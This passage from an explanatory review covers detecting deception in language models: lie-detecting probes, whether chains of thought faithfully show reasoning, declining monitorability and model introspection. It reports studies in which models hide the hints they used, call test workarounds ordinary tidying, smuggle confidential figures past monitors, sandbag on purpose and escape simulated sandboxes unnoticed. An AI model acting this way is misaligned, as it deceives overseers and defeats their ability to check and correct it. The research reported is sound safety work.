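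The table shows median balanced accuracy on lies that models were told to tell and on lies that Cooney trained them to tell. Guessing scores 0.50.

| Probe | Lies on instruction | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 |

A judge that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an unfair advantage because Cooney had selected models that wrote their hidden beliefs in their reasoning. The first probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on these lies, so it usually scored a lie higher than a truth, but the threshold set on ordinary replies was poorly placed for separating them.

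The first probe also did no better than chance on an ordinary model that Cooney had only told to hide the user's gender, so its failure had more to do with this kind of secret than with training. Did-You-Lie scored 0.85, which suggests that training made the secret harder for it to detect.

All of Cooney's detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71 across 31 models ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. This result covers only lies that the models were instructed to tell, and none of the models had been trained to evade the detectors.

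### A larger and more varied collection of lies

Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI got much better results on the same model organisms. In *Telling FIBS*, they trained probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model believes to be false, without trying to establish an intention to deceive. In most of the training data, the conversation itself contains the truth. For example, an assistant might give a false answer and then say "Yes" when the user asks whether it answered accurately. The labels therefore don't depend on a theory of what a particular model believes, and researchers can reuse the data for other models.

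Their largest probes read several layers and many tokens. The researchers often added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and had the model process "Yes" as its answer in one run and "No" in another. They used the difference between the two scores, which cancels anything about the conversation that raises both. The comparison-question test similarly compares two responses from the same person.

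In one test, two model organisms denied having the same hidden goal. Only one had been trained to have it, so only its denials were lies. With the chain of thought removed, nothing in the text could distinguish the lies from the honest denials, but a probe did so with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. This resembles a concealed information test, in which suspects deny everything but only the culprit recognises the right detail.

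On five of the eight organisms, the probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. Part of the improvement over Cooney's results may come from cleaner labels, because the researchers kept only lies that a reader of the chain of thought also flagged, and honest denials that the reader didn't flag. The probe was not clearly better than a simpler method, which compares the probabilities that the model gives to admitting and denying a falsehood. That method had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. The model would say "no" whether it was lying or honestly denying, but the probability it gave to "yes" relative to "no" distinguished the two cases about as well as its activations did.

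Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested whether probes can detect an assistant doing something it shouldn't. They gave models a legitimate task on a computer and, in some runs, secretly told them to do a second, harmful one. After each command, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and the answer "No", then read the activations. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 in one set of environments, compared with 0.977 for the best text-reading monitor, which saw the model's actions but not its reasoning.

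At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the gap was larger. Among steps taken after the sabotage had begun, a probe on one large Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more than a monitor based on another large model, Kimi K3. But the 1% rate applies to each step, so if the errors were independent, an honest assistant would have a 63% chance of setting off at least one false alarm in a 100-step task.

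### How much of the model a detector needs to see

Developers are reluctant to let outsiders read their models' activations, so it matters how much this access improves lie detection. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* describes an experiment with four models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. The detectors were trained on examples from Liars' Bench in which models had been instructed to lie about whether a statement was true. The researchers first gave a detector only the text of the reply, then added a summary of its token probabilities, and finally added activations one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output.

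The first layer of activations raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer by 0.01 or less. A detector with this one layer reached 0.92 with 100 labelled examples and 0.98 with 3,000. A detector without activations reached 0.90 with 3,000 examples, slightly less than the first detector reached with 100. The benefit varied between models because the text alone gave 0.78 for Mistral but 0.91 for Gemma.

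The advantage shrank or vanished on other kinds of lies from Liars' Bench. With all the data and layers, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie in the training data to 0.67 on new kinds. In one new kind, a model answers questions about dangerous topics correctly in a neutral setting but incorrectly when the user seems to want to cause harm. The AUROC on these lies was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing, and adding activations made the detectors slightly worse. More training examples also often reduced performance on new kinds of lies. The detectors had probably learned features specific to the lies they were trained on.

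Wrong labels in the test may explain some of the failure. Cooney had another model check Llama's answers in that part of Liars' Bench, and its labels differed from 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" ones. The second model will have made mistakes too, but with so many labels in doubt, even a perfect lie detector could score badly.

### Instructed lies and real ones

Both the polygraph and the probe measure something that tends to accompany lying, and both need examples already labelled as lies. Most of these examples come from mock crimes or from models told to lie, so Freud's objection to mock trials applies to both. The fall from 0.99 to 0.67 gives an idea of how much this can matter. On Llama, performance fell least on a game in which the system prompt can also tell the model to lie, as expected if the detector had partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie.

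Tests on political censorship are closer to a field study, because no researcher told the models to answer falsely. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on models' answers to 90 politically sensitive questions. Every type of probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. However, they excluded answers that another language model, used as a judge, rated neither fully truthful nor maximally deceptive, and these borderline answers are probably the hardest to classify. The result still shows that probes trained mainly on artificial lies can detect some lies that researchers did not request.

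Researchers can also test a probe by steering, which means changing the model's activations to see whether its answers change. The polygraph has no equivalent test, since making a suspect's heart beat faster won't make him lie. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* describes a 2023 experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues identified activations associated with truthful answers and held them at high values. This raised a LLaMA model's accuracy from 36% to 65% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

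This is good evidence that the activations influenced the answers. It doesn't show that the model was lying before, since steering might also make it more cautious or less inclined to repeat popular beliefs. The same check could help with the problem of fiction. If pushing the activations along a probe's weights makes a model tell stories instead of lies, the probe has learned to detect fiction rather than lying.

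### Falsehoods that a probe can't catch

A probe for lies can't catch a false statement that the model doesn't represent as false. If a model has learned a wrong date, its activations may look the same as when it gives a correct one. The polygraph has the same limit, since a witness who sincerely remembers the wrong man isn't trying to deceive anyone. Hollinsworth and colleagues also exclude statements that are true but misleading. An assistant could write "all the tests I ran passed" after running one test out of fifty, and their probes aren't meant to detect that.

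Their least successful result shows how hard it can be to tell whether a probe missed a lie or there was no lie to detect. On the model trained to do badly at mathematics, the AUROC for its denials was only 0.63. After further tests, they concluded that the model didn't necessarily believe it had this goal when asked about it. When the conversation already included an example of its deliberate mistakes, the AUROC rose to 0.93, so the same denial seems to have become a lie once the model could see that evidence.

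What a model represents as true can also depend on the user. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally with users of the free service. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of the denials to business customers but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the persona serving free users "believes" it has no such goal. If so, a safety tester with a free account could ask about Bird Labs, get a denial that the probe doesn't flag, and never learn that the model steers business customers towards the company.

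## Whether written reasoning shows how an answer was reached

Few people can read a model's activations, but many models now write out a chain of thought in ordinary text before they answer. Developers rely on this text a good deal, as OpenAI did when its monitoring system judged that a model had knowingly misreported an equation. How far anyone should trust such evidence depends on whether the model needs the writing to reach its answer or has already reached it and is writing an argument for it.

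### Convincing, faithful and monitorable

An assistant might call a setting safe because the programmer said he was pretty sure it was, but write that the timeout is 30 seconds and the server allows 60. This explanation is unfaithful because it replaces what produced the answer, the programmer's opinion, with a different reason. It is still convincing, and someone who knows the server may find no fault in it.

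Monitorability is a looser standard than faithfulness. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines it as the degree to which we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. An incomplete chain of thought can be enough for that. If the assistant writes "he seems sure, no need to open the file" and follows it with a muddled paragraph about timeouts, the programmer still learns what he needed to know, which is that the assistant relied on his confidence instead of checking the file. A chain of thought can also be faithful but useless to a monitor, for example if the model records every step in a shorthand that no reader can follow.

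A reader can tell from the text alone whether it convinces him, but not whether it is faithful.

### Thinking aloud

Psychologists faced a similar problem with people. *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), by K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, argued that what people say about their thinking can be good or poor evidence, depending on the conditions. It is best when they simply say whatever is passing through their minds during a task. Someone multiplying 36 by 24 in his head may mutter "four sixes are twenty-four, carry two". He is already holding these numbers in short-term memory, so saying them takes little extra work.

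If an experimenter asks someone afterwards how he did a sum, he has to remember, and he may fill the gaps with how people generally do such sums. If she asks him to explain himself as he works, he has to look for reasons he wasn't otherwise thinking about, and this changes the thinking she wanted to observe.

Psychologists can partly check whether spoken reasoning shows how people reached an answer by comparing people who think aloud with people who work in silence. Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 such comparisons in 2011. Thinking aloud had practically no effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03), while describing or explaining thoughts improved it. Even plain thinking aloud misses a lot, such as how a fluent reader recognises a word, because practised steps don't enter short-term memory.

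A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so the timing resembles thinking aloud. (Explanations written after the answer raise the separate problem of self-report.) But Ericsson and Simon trusted thinking aloud mainly because it left people's thinking unchanged, whereas writing out the reasoning often changes a language model's answer. The change is usually for the better, which is why developers train models to reason this way. Every token the model writes becomes part of its input, so the text is more like the working a person does on paper.

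This could make a chain of thought better evidence of how an answer was reached than anything a person says aloud, at least when the answer depends on the written reasoning. Otherwise, the chain is only an explanation written before the answer.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can test for that dependence by slipping something into the question that they know will affect the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this with two models trained to reason in writing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, using a method that Turpin and colleagues had introduced two years earlier:

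1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say D.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to another option, say C. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favours C, or a line of invented metadata containing the answer.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to C. Nothing else in the prompt has changed, so the hint probably caused the switch.
4. Read the chain of thought in those cases and count how often it mentions the hint.

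Some answers would have changed anyway, because the software draws tokens at random. A careful test therefore also measures how often the model picks C without a hint.

Claude mentioned the hints it used in 25% of cases, and R1 did so in 39%. Some hints were especially important to disclose, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system, followed by the answer. Claude mentioned these hints in 41% of cases and R1 in 19%.

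When the models left out the hint, they wrote long arguments for the answer it had given them. These chains of thought were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned the hint, so brevity doesn't seem to explain the omission.

Chen and colleagues then rewarded Claude for right answers to hard mathematics and coding problems, hoping it would depend more on its written reasoning. The share of hints it mentioned rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. They also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do so over 99% of the time, but in most of the test environments they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In Anthropic's example, a medical question about what increases the risk of cancer comes with a hint that the answer is fish, and the model writes a long case for fish without mentioning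 the hint.

These numbers are striking, but they come from an artificial situation. Exam questions don't normally include the answer, and these were easy enough that the models could often have answered them without written reasoning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a model might have to reveal its real reasoning on a harder task.

### Other models, other judges

Newer models vary widely on the same test. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hints. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The share of those runs in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged hints that play on their tendency to agree with people,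 like the programmer's remark that he was pretty sure, 53.9% of the time, less often than most other kinds.

The measured rate of faithfulness depends partly on what counts as acknowledging a hint, so a threefold rise in a year does not establish that chains of thought became three times as faithful. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On the agreeableness hints, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance.

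Whether the reader sees the chain of thought or only the final answer matters even more. By a keyword count, the models referred to the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their final answers, so a user who sees only the answer will miss most of the admissions. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. A more ordinary explanation is that answers are short and nobody had asked how the models reached them.

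### Yes to both questions

Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions. The researchers ask a model whether one river is longer than another, then ask again in a separate conversation with the rivers swapped. The right answer is "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. On many pairs, some models gave the same answer to both questions, with a plausible argument each time. A model might cite different lengths for the same rivers in the two conversations. It must have built at least one of the two arguments to fit an answer that came from somewhere else, such as a tendency to say "yes" to questions of that form.

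The rate of such contradictions was as high as 13% for one production model, GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.04% for the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written reasoning switched on.

That is the same Claude that failed to mention three quarters of the hints it had used. The two results are compatible because the contradiction rate is a share of all question pairs, while the hint result covers only cases in which researchers had already influenced the answer. The contradiction test also catches only biases that depend on the order of the question, so a low score is reassuring about that kind of rationalising but is little evidence about other kinds. For example, a model that always favours the river it has read more about will never contradict itself, but may still be making up its reasons.

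### Why long reasoning has to be written down

One argument is that the way a model is built limits how unfaithful its written reasoning can be. At each layer, attention can use only the lists of numbers that the layer below produced for earlier tokens. A result that the model works out in layer 70 at one position can't enter layer 5 at the next, because everything in layer 5 is computed from layers 1 to 4. The result can reach the lower layers only through a written token, which the software draws using the last layer's output and feeds into the first layer.

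If we count a layer's work at one position as one step, a model with *L* layers can do at most *L* steps in a single pass where each depends on the one before, and roughly *n* × *L* by the time it has written *n* tokens. With 80 layers, that is 80 steps before the first token and about 40,000 after 500 tokens. A longer prompt lets the model do more steps in parallel but doesn't make the sequence longer. If a task needs 300 steps in strict order, an 80-layer model has to write something down along the way.

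The argument has gaps. Nobody knows in advance how many steps a task needs, and a model may have learned a shortcut. It could also, in principle, encode intermediate results in its choice of synonyms rather than state them in plain English.

A language model has to write out its working when a problem takes many steps, but a motive may take hardly any working. This matters to a programmer who doubts his assistant. "He wants a yes, so say yes" fits easily into one forward pass, so the assistant can settle on that silently and then write out a plausible calculation about timeouts. An elaborate plan to conceal a mistake across several files probably takes too many steps to make without writing some of them down.

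### Hints that take work to decode

Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the argument in 2025 with a variation on the planted hint. In the simple version, a tag near the question contained a wrong answer. In the complex version, the model had to do arithmetic to work out the hinted wrong answer, such as "divide 17 × 23 by 4 and move forward from A by the remainder". (The remainder is 3, so the hinted answer is D.) Google's Gemini models often followed the simple hint without mentioning it. They seldom followed the complex one, and when they did, the chain of thought usually included the arithmetic.

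*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, October 2026) repeated the experiment on eleven models from six families. It used only questions that each model could normally answer, because a model that doesn't know the answer has more reason to take a hint. The main measure was how often a model followed the hint without acknowledging it, minus how often it picked the same option with no hint. For simple hints, this ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it fell to nearly zero in most models and to 5 points in GPT-5.5. The main exception was a Qwen model, at 17 points, though it received a different kind of complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints quite often but almost always said so.

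This supports the argument but doesn't quite prove it, because the experiment's results fit two explanations. A model may ignore a complex hint because it can't decode the hint without writing out its reasoning, or because having to spell out the cheating makes it less likely to cheat. In the second case, the protection comes from the model's character rather than a limit on its abilities, and training could change that.

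Dhoot and colleagues also measured how much each model needed a chain of thought by comparing its accuracy at decoding a hint with and without one, for five kinds of puzzle. The need depended on the model as much as on the puzzle. When the puzzle was multiplying long numbers, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell by 44 to 56 points without a chain of thought, while Opus 4.8's fell by at most 12. A safety argument that holds for one model therefore may not hold for another.

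Even on puzzles that a model could solve without writing anything down, it tended to write out the solution. No model followed the hint without mentioning it in more than 30% of cases on any puzzle. The researchers guess that training has made writing out the solution a habit. The habit helps anyone who has to monitor these models, but it gives less assurance than if the models were unable to solve the puzzles without writing.

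OLMo 3, an open model whose developers have published its intermediate versions, provides some evidence of how such habits form. After the stage in which it learned to imitate example answers, the model followed hints most often, but its written reasoning showed this openly. It would work out the right answer, point out the conflict with the hinted one, and describe switching to the hinted one. After the next stage, which trains on judges' preferences between pairs of answers, it followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to construct a justification and present the hinted answer as its own finding. The evidence comes from only one model family, but the change is what one would expect if judges prefer a good argument to an admission.

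### Writing to order

A model could also undermine monitoring by controlling what its chain of thought contains. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that reasoning models mostly failed when told to follow a rule about the reasoning itself, such as avoiding a certain word, while solving a problem. They could follow similar rules in their answers. OpenAI considered this good news, since a model that can't follow such rules is unlikely to be able to hide a plan from someone reading its reasoning.

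The reassuring result held for about six months. Forkast reports that the controllability score rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms a significant increase and adds that, unlike in earlier models, controllability grew especially during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still looking for the cause. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on what Astra writes in its reasoning. Such pressure is the most familiar danger, because penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can stop it from admitting to its conduct without changing that conduct. OpenAI did find that Astra's control over its written reasoning rose together with its ability to do without that reasoning.

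If a model can leave something out of its chain of thought on request, a chain of thought that shows no misconduct is weaker evidence that the model behaved well, because the model might have been able to hide misconduct. This ability doesn't establish that the model leaves things out unasked.

### Less on paper

Astra also writes shorter chains of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested how well another model could detect misbehaviour from each model's reasoning alone, its actions and answers alone, or everything together. Astra was harder to monitor than Sol from its reasoning and from everything together, but easier to monitor from its actions and answers. Astra was harder to monitor mostly because its shorter chains of thought, some of them empty, left out evidence the monitor needed. Much of the gap disappeared when OpenAI compared chains of similar length.

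The gap remained in some tests. In a test of how a patient's opinion influences answers to health questions, the added material shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what OpenAI calls "an independent-looking rationale". This resembles the assistant that agrees with the programmer and then writes about timeouts. Astra's final answers were still more open about the influence than GPT-5.6 Sol's had been. In another test, with coding tasks the model couldn't complete honestly, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code tidying, while its predecessor had more often described its own as a way round the rules. OpenAI doesn't think this is necessarily deliberate, though it fits with more motivated reasoning.

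Astra scored better on actions partly because it was less skilled at hiding confidential figures, though it was just as willing to hide them. When models smuggled these figures into a document, GPT-5.6 Sol used acrostics and image captions, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous blocks of code.

The AI Security Institute found the same trend when it tested models from several companies before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the Institute had anticipated. According to a Chinese news report on this work, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The best of the models tested earlier could solve problems that would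 take such a student about 6 minutes.

This is probably the most important number for the necessity argument. The argument still holds because some tasks remain too long to do silently, but the limit is higher than it was. Forty minutes of a good student's work would be enough to plan quite a lot of harmful behaviour, if the ability carries over from mathematics to planning, which nobody has shown. Dhoot and colleagues found that no model had got round the effect, but their eleven models didn't include Astra, so the finding may already be out of date for the newest models.

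The Institute also had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes, environments meant to restrict what they can reach. A monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused in 64% of its runs even though its safeguards were switched off, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated sequence of actions, much as one would expect from the necessity argument.

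Written reasoning may also depend on who it is for. Psychologists ask people who think aloud to speak as if they were alone, because people start explaining themselves when they address a listener. According to 凤凰网, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its chain of thought that the evaluator was reading it. OpenAI found that just telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

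The Institute's researchers still consider monitoring useful, particularly against conduct that is hard to disguise or that requires long reasoning. Models told to leave something out of their reasoning also have difficulty doing so consistently over tens of thousands of words. But the researchers see no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### Recurrent depth, and what OpenAI has confirmed

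In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved Astra's performance and meant the model would reveal less of its thinking. The technique is called recurrent depth. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a description of it as letting the model work outside the sequential thinking of most reasoning models.

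In an ordinary model, the lists of numbers pass through each layer once per token. With recurrent depth, they pass through some layers several times before the model produces anything. If 40 of 80 layers run four times each, a single pass contains 200 sequential steps instead of 80. The necessity argument still applies, but the model can take two and a half times as many sequential steps before it has to write. Like the other steps, the extra ones produce activations but no words.

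OpenAI has confirmed less than many headlines suggest. It acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor, writes out less of its reasoning, and can do far more without written reasoning. But according to Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI disputed The Information's account. The company denied that Astra's thinking had moved into a hidden layer and described the drop in written reasoning as unintended. The system card gives OpenAI's view that "any architectural changes" don't account for Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Gizmodo reports that Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline in monitorability to models becoming more intelligent.

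These statements don't establish whether Astra uses recurrent depth, or how much, and outsiders can't find out without details that OpenAI hasn't published. The system card's remark about architecture also concerns control over the reasoning, whereas extra passes through the layers would probably help mainly with solving problems silently. In an explainer on looped models, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka leaves open whether the technique has anything to do with hiding chains of thought.

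The cause may matter less for monitoring than the direction of change, but it affects what developers can do. They could agree to avoid a particular design if it is to blame, but they would have nothing so specific to give up if silent reasoning simply improves as models do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seems to expect silent reasoning to improve in this way, since he told reporters that monitoring models' thoughts would keep getting harder.

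### Monitoring a model that doesn't write

Some experimental models go further and replace the written chain of thought. They use the list of numbers from the last layer as the next input, instead of writing a token and using that as an ordinary model does. This method, called latent reasoning, uses less compute because it takes fewer steps, but it leaves no written reasoning to read.

In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (August 2026) examined how much a monitor loses when it can't read a model's reasoning. They compared versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model that answered at once, wrote out their steps, or reasoned in numbers alone. They trained each version to rely on remarks such as "I think the answer is 1020". A monitor then had to decide, from a single run, whether the remark had changed the answer. The remark always gave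 the correct answer, so the monitor couldn't detect its influence by looking for mistakes.

The most consistent monitor was a probe on the activations at the answer, which worked about as well whether or not the model had written out its reasoning. A monitor that read the chain of thought did equally well in mathematics, where the written working often led to a different number from the answer. It did worse on common-sense questions, because many different explanations can support the same answer, so the text shows no obvious mismatch. Ferreira and colleagues also translated the hidden steps back into text and trained a monitor on the translation. This made up for the missing chain of thought in mathematics but not on common-sense questions. They conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the reasoning was in words.

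*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) also supports examining a model's activations. Translating them into words with a tool called the J-lens identified unfaithful chains of thought better than having another model read the chain.

The Llama result offers only limited reassurance. Relying on a user's remark is about the simplest thing a model can do, and models that write out their reasoning often don't mention it either, so written reasoning offered little advantage here to begin with. It should help most with conduct that takes many steps to work out, and a test of a billion-parameter model on school arithmetic provides little evidence about that. The probe was also trained on labelled examples of the habit it was looking for, and the monitors did noticeably worse on unfamiliar common-sense questions.

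## Whether a model can report its own internal states

When an assistant calls a setting safe, the programmer can ask it why. People can usually answer such questions about themselves, but their answers can be sincere and still wrong. Language models also explain themselves readily, and at least some of their explanations don't match what happened inside them. Still, recent experiments suggest that some models can notice certain changes to their own activations, although they are much worse at identifying what changed.

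### Sincere but wrong

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but said they chose it for its knit or sheerness. Nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

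In another experiment, people who had memorised the word pair "ocean–moon" became more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in such cases work out a plausible reason from general ideas about why anyone prefers a product. Part of their evidence was that people who had only read a description of an experiment gave much the same reasons as the participants.

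Their article became one of the most cited in the study of consciousness, but Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that nobody was continuing its experiments. They had developed a new experiment, which they called choice blindness. In Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, people looked at two photographed faces and chose the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, except that in three of 15 trials he used a card trick to hand them the rejected one instead.

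*Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that people failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time, and that some justified their choice by a feature only the rejected face had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that the reasons people gave for swapped faces were about as certain, specific and emotional as those they gave for faces they had chosen. So a listener couldn't have told the invented reasons from the others by how they sounded.

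The most extreme cases come from patients whose surgeons had treated severe epilepsy by cutting the fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one of these patients two pictures at once. The left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, saw only a chicken's claw, and the right half saw only a snowy scene. When they asked him to point to related pictures, his right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. He explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

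### What separates a confabulation from a lie

The patient was confabulating, not lying. The half of his brain that controlled speech had not seen the snow, so offering him money for the truth wouldn't have produced a more accurate answer.

In other cases, it is harder to establish whether a speaker knows the true account. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many participants in such experiments notice the swap and keep quiet. They had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer. Eight times, the computer showed them the photograph they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps. After the researchers explained the trick, participants could identify 84% of the swaps, including about five in six of those they had let pass, and they rarely picked out a photograph that hadn't been swapped.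 Their pupils, which widen with surprise, had also widened at swaps they didn't mention.

Ten people never objected. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had still given reasons for choosing them. They were playing along. They knew what they had really chosen, so they weren't confabulating, and they assumed the experimenter knew too, so they weren't quite lying. A language model might similarly play along with a role that seems to fit its prompt.

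Some choice blindness is probably still genuine. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that in interviews after the original experiment, participants confirmed that they hadn't just been afraid to speak up. People also have less reason to suspect a swap in a card trick than on a computer. When Grassi and colleagues repeated their experiment with faces, people later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass.

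### How a model adds 36 and 59

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, adds 36 and 59. They found two computations running in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other used only the last digits and what amounts to a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95.

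The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the researchers had found a different method in the activations.

The researchers had good evidence that the memorised table was real. The same entry, 6 plus 9, was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960. The year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995, and adding the last digits requires 6 plus 9. When the researchers replaced this entry with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

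The model had learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, and nothing in its training required its explanations to match how it added. Its answer therefore resembles those of the shoppers, who also gave the usual reasons for such a choice. There is no sign that the model had access to the true account and withheld it, so "confabulation" fits better than "lie".

This is a fairly mild confabulation, though. "How did you get that?" can also be a request to show that the answer is right, and the school method does that. A person who had rounded 59 up to 60 and then subtracted 1 might well recite the school method too.

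### Four conditions for introspection

A model could also have given the right explanation by luck, or because it had read Anthropic's research. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore sets four conditions that a model's description of its internal state must meet to count as introspection:

1. **Accuracy.** The description is true. The model's account of its addition fails here.
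2. **Grounding.** The description depends on the state, and would change if the state did. A model that calls itself a transformer is right, but only because training taught it to write that.
3. **Internality.** The state doesn't influence the description by way of words the model has already written. A model that notices it has been writing strange replies may be drawing the same conclusion as any other reader, and so may a model that summarises its own chain of thought.
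4. **Metacognitive representation.** The model represents the fact that it is in the state, and doesn't merely turn the state into words.

The last condition is the hardest to test. Suppose researchers push a model's activations towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It may answer "I am thinking about love" because the push has made "love" the most likely next word. That answer is accurate and depends on the activations, but the model may not have registered anything about itself before writing the word. Lindsey addresses this problem by first asking whether the model notices anything unusual. A push towards "love" doesn't by itself make "yes" a more likely answer to that question, so a "yes" caused by the push requires some further processing. He regards this as indirect evidence and doesn't claim to have found the representation itself.

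### Planting a thought

To test grounding, researchers need to know what is in the model's internal state, and the surest way is to put it there. Lindsey calls his method concept injection:

1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer just before it replies. Subtract the average of the activations for many other words. The result is a vector, **v**, that stands for "bread".
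2. In a new conversation, tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its activations and will do so in half of the trials. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
3. In the injection trials, replace the activations **h** at that layer with **h** + α**v**, from just before the question to the end of the reply. The number α sets the strength. In the other trials, change nothing.
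4. Count a success only if the reply is coherent, claims to detect a thought before naming it, and names the right one.

Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the models tested along with Opus 4, succeeded in about 20% of trials. This was at the most favourable strength and layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's released models claimed to detect a thought. (A true false-alarm rate of up to about 3% could still produce no false alarms in 100 trials.)

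The models usually failed. They did not detect injections that were too weak, and when an injection was too strong, the concept dominated the response. A model injected with "vegetables" might write only that fruits and vegetables were good for it. In one trial with "ocean", Opus 4.1 denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm. When the model succeeded, it sometimes added details that no one could check, as when it compared an injected concept to a light coming on in a dark room. Lindsey treats such descriptions as possible embellishment.

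Lindsey tried to rule out some simpler explanations. Injecting a concept might make the model more likely to say "yes" to any question, but it didn't have this effect on unrelated questions whose answer was clearly "no". The model might also report a thought because doing so let it talk about the injected concept, such as bread. When Lindsey told the model that it could discuss any concept if it didn't detect an injected thought, it still reported injections in 18% of trials.

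Another of his experiments is almost choice blindness in reverse. The researchers inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called the word an accident. But if they had also injected "bread" into its activations at an earlier point, it tended to accept the word as its own. The model seems to have compared the word with a trace of what it had been about to say, which the researchers had altered. This comparison gives the model some ability to tell its own words from inserted ones, but not necessarily to say why it chose its words.

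### Apples

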